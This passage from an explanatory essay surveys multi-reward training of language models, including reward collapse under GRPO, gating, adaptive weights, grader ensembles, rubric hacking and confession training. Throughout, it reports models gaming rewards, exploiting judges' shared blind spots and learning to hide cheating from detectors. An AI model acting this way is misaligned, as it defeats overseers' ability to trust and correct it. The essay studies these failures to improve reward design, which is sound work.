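GRPO's rescaling explains how that can happen. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem it can't yet solve, and two of them are short. Those two earn the brevity weight and the other six earn nothing. After rescaling, each short answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each long one −0.58, whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. On a hard problem, a tiny brevity reward pushes the model as strongly as a large one. As answers get shorter, fewer are correct, so brevity alone determines the advantages in more groups.

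With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100 per cent negative answers and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for correctness alone. A weight of 0.1 did work for Qwen3-4B with the same reward, perhaps because the larger model learned to solve problems quickly enough to avoid the collapse. A weight that is safe for one model or reward may therefore not be safe for another.

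Without the division by the standard deviation, a small weight would stay small. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division, but only with equal weights, and it collapsed too. One more experiment could show whether it would work with a small auxiliary weight.

### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

The method that did best, *trust-anchored gating*, makes the auxiliary reward depend on the main one:

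r = R_main × (1 + λR_aux) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the small model, aiming for correctness is worth 0.505 and aiming for brevity only 0.1. Li and colleagues proved that GRPO now settles on correctness for any positive λ, as long as attempts at correctness sometimes succeed.

Compared with training on correctness alone, gating lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 by about five percentage points and shortened its answers by 44 per cent. With gating, one attempt in three was both correct and short, against one in five for the equal sum. The benefit was less clear for Llama models with a brevity reward. Accuracy was 0.766 for two sizes trained on correctness alone, but 0.657 and 0.627 with gating, and the Lagrangian method also stayed above 0.6 for both.

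Designers who aren't sure which reward should be the *anchor*, the one that controls the others, can use an automatic test from Li and colleagues. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how improbable the copy's answers would have been for the original model. The reward whose copy has drifted least becomes the anchor. The idea is that cheating usually involves answers the original model would almost never write, such as a bare guess. Correctness came out as the anchor in every setting. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports, from a preliminary study with a single reward, that a model's weights changed direction more during training when it was learning to cheat.

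Low drift doesn't make a reward important, though. If every answer already earned a reward for politeness, all the advantages would be zero, the copy wouldn't change, and politeness would become the anchor. A designer who knows which reward matters most should choose it as the anchor.

### Giving more weight to whatever lags behind

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure but propose a different remedy in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 out of a possible 3.

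In this case, the summed reward is highest for answers that are correct, tidy and short, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the model gets stuck before it finds them. Once most answers in a group are tidy but wrong, they rarely differ in correctness. The test scores partly support this explanation. An older method that favours whichever reward has improved most recently reached higher accuracy than equal weights, 51.2 against 37.5 per cent, and a higher average across all three scores. Training with equal weights therefore missed a policy that was better even when the three scores counted equally.

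Their remedy recalculates the weights during training. Each reward gets a priority score that multiplies three terms:

- **Shortfall:** softplus(5 × (average of all the rewards − this reward))
- **Volatility:** 1 + (this reward's standard deviation / its mean)
- **Lack of progress:** softplus(−5 × this reward's recent change)

Softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and grows with x. The method then rescales the scores so that the weights average 1.

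Suppose accuracy is at 0.3 and format and length are both at 0.9, and ignore the last two terms. The average is 0.7, so the shortfall term is softplus(2) = 2.13 for accuracy and softplus(−1) = 0.31 for each of the others. The weights are about 2.32, 0.34 and 0.34. A short, well-formatted but wrong answer now earns 0.68, compared with 2 under equal weights, and a correct but long and badly formatted one earns 2.32, compared with 1.

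Training with equal weights lowered the model's average accuracy across three sets of competition mathematics problems from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent. Accuracy reached 60.7 per cent with adaptive weights, but only 45.9 per cent with fixed weights that favoured accuracy two to one. Compared with equal weights, adaptive weights reduced the format score from 94.4 to 70.2 and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3, which seems a reasonable trade-off when hard problems need long answers.

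With PPO, a training method that uses a learned critic instead of group comparisons, equal weights gave 54.3 per cent and adaptive weights gave 57.8. The failure was much milder than with GRPO, so GRPO's way of comparing answers probably accounts for part of it.

### Rescaling each reward separately

Another approach is to rescale each reward before adding them together, much as the advantages were rescaled in the robots with several critics. MO-GRPO and GDPO rescale each reward within a group of answers to the same prompt, and GDPO also rescales the totals across the whole batch.

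Rescaling each reward separately stops one from dominating just because its scores vary more. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantages under ordinary GRPO correlate at 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. When the rewards are rescaled separately, the advantages correlate at 0.71 with each.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show how badly the imbalance can turn out. They trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, and under ordinary GRPO the model avoided difficult Japanese words, then stopped using Japanese altogether. Some of its "translations" were in simple English. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its output was not Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent under MO-GRPO. Fixing the faulty reward also worked.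 Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced ordinary GRPO's figure to 1.2 per cent.

GDPO focuses more on lost information. Suppose the model writes two answers, there are two rewards, and the worse answer earns neither. Under GRPO, the better answer's advantage is 1 whether it earns one reward or both, because rescaling the total removes the difference. Rescaling each reward before adding them gives an advantage of 1 for earning one reward and 2 for earning both.

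Neither method removes the advantage of an easy reward. In *GDPO*'s mathematics experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first declined. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4 per cent of problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, before training, 50.2 per cent after GRPO and 53.1 per cent after GDPO. Cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often this model broke the length limit.

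The GDPO paper then gave the length reward only for correct answers, and accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, still far below the untrained model's 85.6 per cent. In Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, MO-GRPO without a gate scored only 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward. Their theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, and in the small model MO-GRPO sometimes continues to optimise for correctness when η is large enough.

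### Balance or priority

Whether to rebalance all the rewards or give one priority depends mainly on how much the designer knows about them. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that treating rewards equally is a poor choice when one matters more, as safety matters more than style, or when one is less reliable. Adaptive weights share this weakness because they put more weight on any reward that lags. In Li and colleagues' faulty-grader test, only 0.5 per cent of the untrained model's answers were negative. An adaptive method would probably have tried to raise that share, although nobody has tested this.

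Gating needs a main reward that the designer can trust. Mathematics and programming have one, since a program can check the result. A conversation may have to be helpful, honest and kind, with no clear reason to make the rewards for two of these depend on the third. The problem may also be smaller in conversation. In Yuan and colleagues' test on open-ended questions, helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly improved together, and adaptive weights raised the overall score for Qwen3-4B only from 78.9 to 79.5.

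A gate can also discard useful information because, as in the driving tests, a zero doesn't show the model which failures came closer to what the designer wanted. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises gates for this, but also warns against simply adding advantages. If an answer has an advantage of +1 for correctness and −1.5 for length, the total is −0.5, so training discourages the answer even though it is correct.

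A gate may do too little on easy problems because, as *CONCUR* (2026) points out, it limits the auxiliary reward only for answers that fail. If all eight answers are correct and two are short, brevity is the only difference between them, and GRPO's rescaling gives the short ones an advantage of 1.73 whatever the value of λ. The model could learn from easy problems to be too brief on hard ones, which may explain some of the accuracy lost with gating. *CONCUR* lets the auxiliary reward separate tied answers only while that reward agrees with the main one more often than it contradicts it.

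Developers have used gates on more than two rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a search agent with rewards for supporting its answers with sources, keeping costs down and avoiding repeated searches. Simply adding the rewards together failed, and making these rewards depend on the accuracy of the answer fixed the problem. This is one developer's experience, not a controlled comparison.

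Most of the evidence for this failure comes from auxiliary rewards that researchers chose to demonstrate it. A sensible developer wouldn't reward negative numbers, and a limit of 200 tokens is severe for hard mathematics. A less artificial case is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI made the changes together, its account can't establish how much the added reward contributed.

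Animals don't seem to gate one need on another in this way. The thirsty mice did not wait for complete safety before they drank, and hunger made animals accept more danger. Adaptive weights are a closer match, since they make a reward count for more as it falls further behind, much as food matters more to an animal as it gets hungrier. That suits a body, which will die if it lacks any one of several things for too long. It suits mathematics problems less well, because a short wrong answer is useless even if the model's previous answers were too long.

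## Whether more reward channels make hacking harder

Training on an equal sum of rewards taught a small language model to guess, but a better rule for combining the same rewards avoided the worst of the damage. So extra channels might still make a reward harder to hack if the designer combines them well. A new channel could measure something the others leave out, and an exploit that works on one grader may not work on another.

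### What an incomplete reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about many attributes of the world but can put only some of them into the reward. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point the agent can raise one only by lowering another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's true value is the sum of the four scores. Resources are limited, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, for a total of 18.8, and none can fall below zero. An agent that maximises the sum of the attributes in its reward ends up as follows.

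| Attributes in the reward | Final scores | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Revenue, engagement | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement, diversity | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Each added channel improves the result, but only the complete set leaves the site better off than it was at the start. The damage may also take time to appear. If the reward covers two attributes and the agent shifts resources evenly towards them, it passes through a point where all four attributes are at 5, so the true value rises to 20 before it falls to 14.1.

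Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem is that, for any outcome the designer names, the agent will eventually produce a worse one if even one missing attribute can fall low enough. The theorem applies to any incomplete reward that rises with the attributes it contains, even if it omits only one attribute out of a hundred.

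The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes its reward. It also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is often true when each attribute brings diminishing benefits. Finally, it assumes that the reward measures its own attributes correctly, so it covers missing channels but not faulty ones. The theorem supports making the set of channels complete more than it supports just adding channels, although adding them limits the damage when the attributes still missing can't fall very far, as in the table.

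### Fooling several graders at once

Suppose three graders each wrongly pass 10 per cent of bad answers, and their mistakes are independent. If an answer is rewarded only when all three pass it, 0.1 per cent of bad answers (0.1³) get through, so cheating succeeds 100 times less often than with one grader. Success becomes nearly three times more common than with one grader if any single approval is enough, because at least one of the three passes 27.1 per cent of bad answers (1 − 0.9³).

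Now suppose each grader alone still passes 10 per cent of bad answers, but 5 per cent of bad answers contain a trick that fools all three. The graders' other mistakes are independent.

| Rule for passing an answer | Bad answers passed, independent mistakes | Bad answers passed, half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one grader approves | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| At least two approve | 2.8% | 5.8% |
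| All three approve | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Requiring agreement now lets through 50 times as many bad answers as before, and more graders with the same blind spot would hardly help.

Training also gives a model many chances to find the graders' mistakes. If each bad answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing and a model tries 1,000 different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat any that pass.

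### Reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these ideas on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained an *ensemble*, a group of five reward models that all learned to predict the same human preferences, using the same data but different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In some tests the team mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

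They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, λ × variance. Suppose an answer exploits a flaw in one reward model and gets 5 from it but 1 from the other four, while an honest answer gets 1.5 from all five. The mean is higher for the exploiting answer, 1.8 to 1.5. The lowest score is higher for the honest answer, 1.5 to 1, and so is the penalised mean, 1.5 to 0.52 when λ is 0.5.

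The team first used the ensembles for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. With mislabelled data, the mean eventually gave worse answers as n increased to 12,500, but the two cautious rules did not. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with mislabelled ones. When the team instead trained the model on the rewards, the cautious rules reduced hacking, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

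Experiments with real human comparisons gave less encouraging results. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models made better ensembles when they were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in later training. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the summaries selected by the separately pretrained ensemble above the original model's 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model.

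Some reward hacks worked on every reward model in the ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Training had pushed the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the human data, and all the reward models made the same mistake in scoring them.

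A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why adding more reward models can't fix this. If designers average n reward models drawn independently from the same training process, the effect of their random errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and the result approaches what training on the process's average reward would give. Errors that the models share remain in that average, so if every model overrates lists by about half a point, the average of a thousand models will too.

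### Graders from different companies

Designers who use models from different companies may not get independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give one third. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. Models used as judges gave weaker models too much credit, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

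Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of judges choosing the better of two answers. They convert n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' mistakes. For ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the invented example of three graders with a shared blind spot, the correlation was only about 0.47.

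The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The judges also saw ordinary answers, not answers from a model trained to please them. Shared mistakes probably matter more in training, because a model can learn to exploit them.

A different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models made many of the same mistakes. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters, but which of these it was could not be determined from the data.

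### Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

A second channel can instead estimate when the first is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reversed the novelty bonus used in random network distillation. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its error is larger for unusual answers, where the reward model is less reliable, so they subtract it:

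score = reward − λ × prediction error

In best-of-n tests, a 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The figures below are the percentages of questions for which each rule chose a correct answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard is a varied reasoning test that was not used to train the small network.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best result | GSM8K, 512 answers | BigBench-Hard, best result | BigBench-Hard, 512 answers |
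|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but a new channel can't always make up for a bad one. On BigBench-Hard, combining the penalty with the reward model did worse than using the penalty alone, because the reward model was badly wrong there and still influenced the choice.

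The method treats unfamiliarity as a warning, as the mice did with a strange object, so it may reject an original answer that is correct. The experiments also used the method only to choose among finished answers, so they did not test whether a model trained against the penalty might learn to write wrong answers that look typical.

### Rubrics with many items

A *rubric* splits the judgement of an answer into many small channels. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric for each question and gives every item a weight. Essential items cover critical facts and safety checks, important items cover reasoning and completeness, optional items cover style, and pitfall items cover common mistakes. During training, another language model checks the answer against the rubric, and its verdicts are weighted and combined into a reward.

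Rubrics allow training on questions that no program can mark, and they can catch faults that a simple check would miss. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise false reasoning steps in mathematics even when the final answer is correct. It also cites a project in which combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

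Models can hack rubrics in two ways, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They can exploit a judge that gives credit for items the answer doesn't satisfy, or they can satisfy every item while getting worse at something the rubric omits, such as relevance or conciseness. A stronger judge reduces the first problem but can't remove the second. In one comparison, the trained model beat the original when strong judges used the rubric and lost when the same class of judge assessed the answers without it. The incomplete-reward theorem would lead us to expect this, since even a long rubric leaves something out.

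*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked the problem during training by grading answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. The training judge's scores kept rising, while the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell. On difficult health questions, the gap between them grew from 29 per cent to as much as 44 per cent. A training judge that was too generous by a fixed amount would not produce this pattern, although the stronger judge could also have become less reliable as the answers changed.

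The proposed remedy is to randomly leave out some items at every step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into the judge to study how they lead to hacking. Typical exploits include flattery, self-praise and long answers.

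### Agents with a missing channel

Language model agents also exploit what a reward omits. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid-world games into text. In several games, the agent sees one reward while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they actually want. In a game where a supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 on the visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score. In a boat race, much like the CoastRunners agent, it stepped on and off one rewarded square instead of going round the course.

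Further training on the visible reward widened the gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models were already good enough to find an easy source of reward, and they settled on it before discovering a safer strategy. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether adding the hidden score as a reward channel would have helped.

Such a channel would also need careful interpretation. In a game about accepting interruption, a version of Qwen3 got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect and walked into it. In a tomato-watering game, some models' scores suggested they were exploiting the way the game reports its state. Extra graders would add no protection if they all relied on the same false report.

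### More targets, and a reason to hide

Every added reward also gives the model something else to exploit. Suppose a rubric has ten items worth one point each, and a judge wrongly credits each missing item 10 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, an answer that satisfies none of the items still has a 65 per cent chance of earning at least one point. When the points are summed, each of these mistakes raises the total reward. An easy reward can also dominate training even when the grader makes no mistakes, as the brevity rewards showed.

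A channel that penalizes misconduct has a further problem, which is that it also rewards the model for hiding misconduct. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 on average, cheating earns 1, and a detector catches half of all cheating and subtracts 1 each time. Cheating then earns 0.5 on average, less than honesty. But if the model learns to hide its cheating so that the detector catches only one case in ten, cheating earns 0.9 on average, more than honesty.

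In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how models and graders can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. They also warn that a model that learns to exploit a grader can go on to hide its intentions, and that this behavior may survive later safety training. The survey makes the danger plausible but doesn't measure how often adding a misconduct penalty would cause it.

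### Rewarding a confession separately

One way to avoid this incentive is to have different channels reward different outputs. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce an answer and then, on request, a *confession*. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties. The answer is scored as usual for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

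For example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences although the counts were wrong, then wrote in the confession that it had not complied.

In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare the method to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it gained by cheating. Suppose cheating earns 1 for the answer, and an honest confession earns another 1. A false denial earns 1 only if it fools the judge, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Confessing then gives a total of 2, while denying gives 1.1 on average. If confessing cancelled the reward for the answer, it would give only 1, which is less than the model would get by denying.

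Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes nearly all these failures to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

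A second experiment used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher with the weak judge but lower with a stronger one. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a false one that convinces a judge. If so, honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, so training against a weak judge can improve the confessions even as it makes the answers worse. This might not hold for a more capable model that could easily write convincing lies.

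Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, because the model still has the same incentive to cheat in its answer. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computation. A model can't confess to a fault it doesn't recognise, so the method may not help much when an agent has learned the wrong goal and takes it for the right one. If developers later penalised the model for what it had admitted, it would again have an incentive to deny it.

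### When an extra channel helps

An extra channel is most useful if it measures something that matters, that the agent can affect, and that no other channel covers. Designers can't list everything people care about, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model they can instead stop the agent from changing attributes the reward leaves out, or keep revising the reward to include whatever matters most at the time. In the model, doing both leads to the best possible outcome. In practice, it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed, and designers can revise the reward only if the agent doesn't interfere.

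If the new channel is another grader of the same quality, its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the existing graders. Designers can check this by comparing the graders' verdicts with a small set of trusted labels, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. A more varied panel can be less accurate. Adding five small open models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

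The right rule for combining graders depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad answer or reject a good one. If three independent graders each reject 10 per cent of good answers, a rule that requires all three to approve rejects 27.1 per cent of them. That may be acceptable for a command that could delete a company's files, but it would needlessly reject many good answers to harmless questions.

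Designers also have to decide what each channel should affect during training. A misconduct score that affects the answer's reward may discourage cheating or encourage the model to hide it, while a score that affects only the confession's reward can reward the model for admitting that it cheated. Some channels may be more useful if they aren't used in training. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* could reveal the decline partly because the model had never trained on its scores.

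## Learning aids, final goals and what the trained agent pursues

OpenAI's confession reward changed what a model admitted without changing the reward for its answers. Other teaching signals can also train only part of a learner. A signal may train a network's *representation* (the features it picks out of its observations), train the policy directly, or leave the finished agent with a *terminal objective*, something the agent pursues for its own sake. A signal is *auxiliary* if it helps learning but the designer doesn't want the finished agent to pursue it. (Li and colleagues used "auxiliary" for a secondary reward that the designer does want, such as brevity.) An agent can learn from thousands of signals and pursue only one, so we can't tell how many goals it has by counting its signals.

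### Many predictions, one goal or none

In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave a robot many small learners called demons. Each demon predicts one thing about the future by learning a value function for its own invented reward. For example, in a game that pays +1 for a win, a demon with a reward of 1 for every move can predict how much longer the game will last. On the robot, one demon predicted the time until it would hit a wall. Another predicted how long the wheels would take to stop, and adjusted its prediction when the floor changed from carpet to wood.

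Eight other demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading while the robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps. When the researchers paused learning and gave one demon control, the robot turned to the position that maximised that demon's sensor reading, or kept spinning if the sensor measured wheel speed. A demon's reward became the robot's goal only while that demon was in control. These experiments had no main reward that the predictions could help maximise, and Sutton and colleagues only suggested ways to use the predictions.

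Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, did have a main reward, the score in a game. Their agent, UNREAL, also trained on extra tasks that shared its network for vision and memory. In *pixel control*, it learned how to change the picture as much as possible in each square of a grid. In *reward prediction*, it guessed from three recent frames whether the next one would bring a reward. It also gave its critic extra practice on stored experience. Training reduced a weighted sum of losses, each of which measures how badly the network does one task:

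L = L_main + λ₁L_critic + λ₂L_pixels + λ₃L_prediction

The agent never acted on what it learned about changing pixels. The task helped because learning how to change the picture gave the network features that were also useful for playing. In a set of three-dimensional mazes and similar games, UNREAL reached 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for the same agent without the extra tasks. It also learned about ten times faster.

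The weights λ on UNREAL's auxiliary tasks don't change the reward, whereas β, the weight on a curiosity bonus, does. A noisy television would give UNREAL's pixel task more changes to learn from but earn the agent no points. Because the tasks are separate from the reward, the designers could also train the reward predictor on a skewed sample, in which half the sequences led to a reward. If only one in 100 does so in real play, a critic trained on that sample would expect rewards 50 times too often. The predictor's overestimates do no such damage because the agent doesn't use them to choose or judge actions.

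The separation isn't complete, because all the tasks shape the same features. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that giving pixel control too much weight could bias the features towards whatever changes the picture most, and so lead the agent to seek out random scenes. The paper reports no experiment showing this.

### Will the agent pay for it?

A trained network's goals may not match the reward in its code, so we have to work them out from its behaviour, as we do for an animal.

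One test is to stop the learning and then make the agent give up reward to get whatever used to trigger the signal. If novelty was only a way of finding the goal, a trained agent should walk past a new object when stopping to look would reduce its reward. Giving up reward isn't conclusive evidence that the agent is pursuing novelty, because a habit can also reduce reward. An agent that pursues something should take an unfamiliar route to it, whereas a habit repeats the old movements. Another test is to break the link between the signal and the main reward. For example, an agent that wanted keys only to open doors should ignore them when it can see that no doors are left.

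Switching off the signal is less informative because a network no longer uses its reward once learning has stopped, so the trained CoastRunners boat would keep circling even if nobody counted the points.

Action prediction errors don't look like an objective, since mice neither sought nor avoided stimulation that imitated these errors. A trained mouse might miss out on water because it kept turning toward the side that used to be rewarded, but habit would explain that. The mouse would show that it wanted predictable actions only if it made an effort to seek out situations where its actions were predictable.

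Curiosity bonuses are meant as learning aids, but they often pass the test for an objective. The agents in the key-and-door grid put off finishing, and the Montezuma's Revenge agent kept jumping over a skull. Copies of these agents that had stopped learning would follow the same policies. A good animal experiment would require a thirsty mouse to give up some of its water to inspect new objects, after it had learned that such objects never lead to anything.

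Safety easily passes the test, because thirsty mice gave up water to avoid a monster that never hurt them. Safety is therefore an objective of the mouse, but the mouse isn't necessarily trying to keep dopamine low in the tail of its striatum. The dopamine signal seems to teach the mouse caution rather than being what the mouse avoids. Researchers could check this by silencing the signal only after a mouse had learned to stay away.

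### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

It might seem that the reward should match the designer's objective as closely as possible. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that it often shouldn't. They start with a *fitness function*, F, which scores an agent's whole life. The best reward is then the one that leads this particular agent, with its own way of learning, to the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into:

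r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r)

They tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners varied between the agent's lives but stayed the same within each one. Fitness went up by 1 for every step the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of getting thirsty again at each step.

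The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gets 0.04 less reward per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst itself does not reduce fitness. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone had a penalty of this kind. Fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents were hardly ever thirsty but had low fitness.

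A learner with unlimited time could work out from the food reward alone that it needs to drink. This one had 75,000 steps, and with the penalty it could learn straight away that thirst was bad. Water matters in all the environments, so the designer can build that knowledge into the reward, but each agent has to learn for itself where the water is.

On this view, an animal's rewards for food, water and safety are proxies for reproduction. They evolved because they help the animal learn behavior that leads to reproduction, but the animal pursues them as final goals. If the agent in the grid were born into a world without food, it would still go and drink, even though drinking could no longer improve its fitness. Similarly, a designer who gives an agent useful proxies should expect it to keep pursuing them where they no longer help, though they may improve its performance in the environments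 they were designed for.

The experiment supports using a reward that differs from the objective. It doesn't show that the reward needs several channels, because each of the 3,240 candidate rewards was a single number that depended on two needs.

### Byrnes's learner and its built-in teacher

A thirst penalty needs only a sensor for thirst. It is harder to see how genes could make a person feel ashamed in front of a colleague, since no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent colleagues. An essay in Asterisk describes a theory about this by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety.

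Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It supplies the rewards and other training signals, and does its own simple sensory processing, which can detect things like faces and sudden movement.

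The two parts communicate through what Byrnes calls *Thought Assessors*, circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. An assessor starts with inputs from many neurons and keeps those that improve its predictions. For example, a baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as when tickled. An assessor that learns to predict this laughter may later respond to more abstract cases of harmless danger, such as a joke. The steering subsystem has no concept of jokes, but it can use the assessor's prediction to react to one.

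Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, while others predict tears, goosebumps or running away. Each would have its own teaching signal, but a prediction of goosebumps is not a goal, just as a Horde demon's prediction of when the wheels will stop is not a goal.

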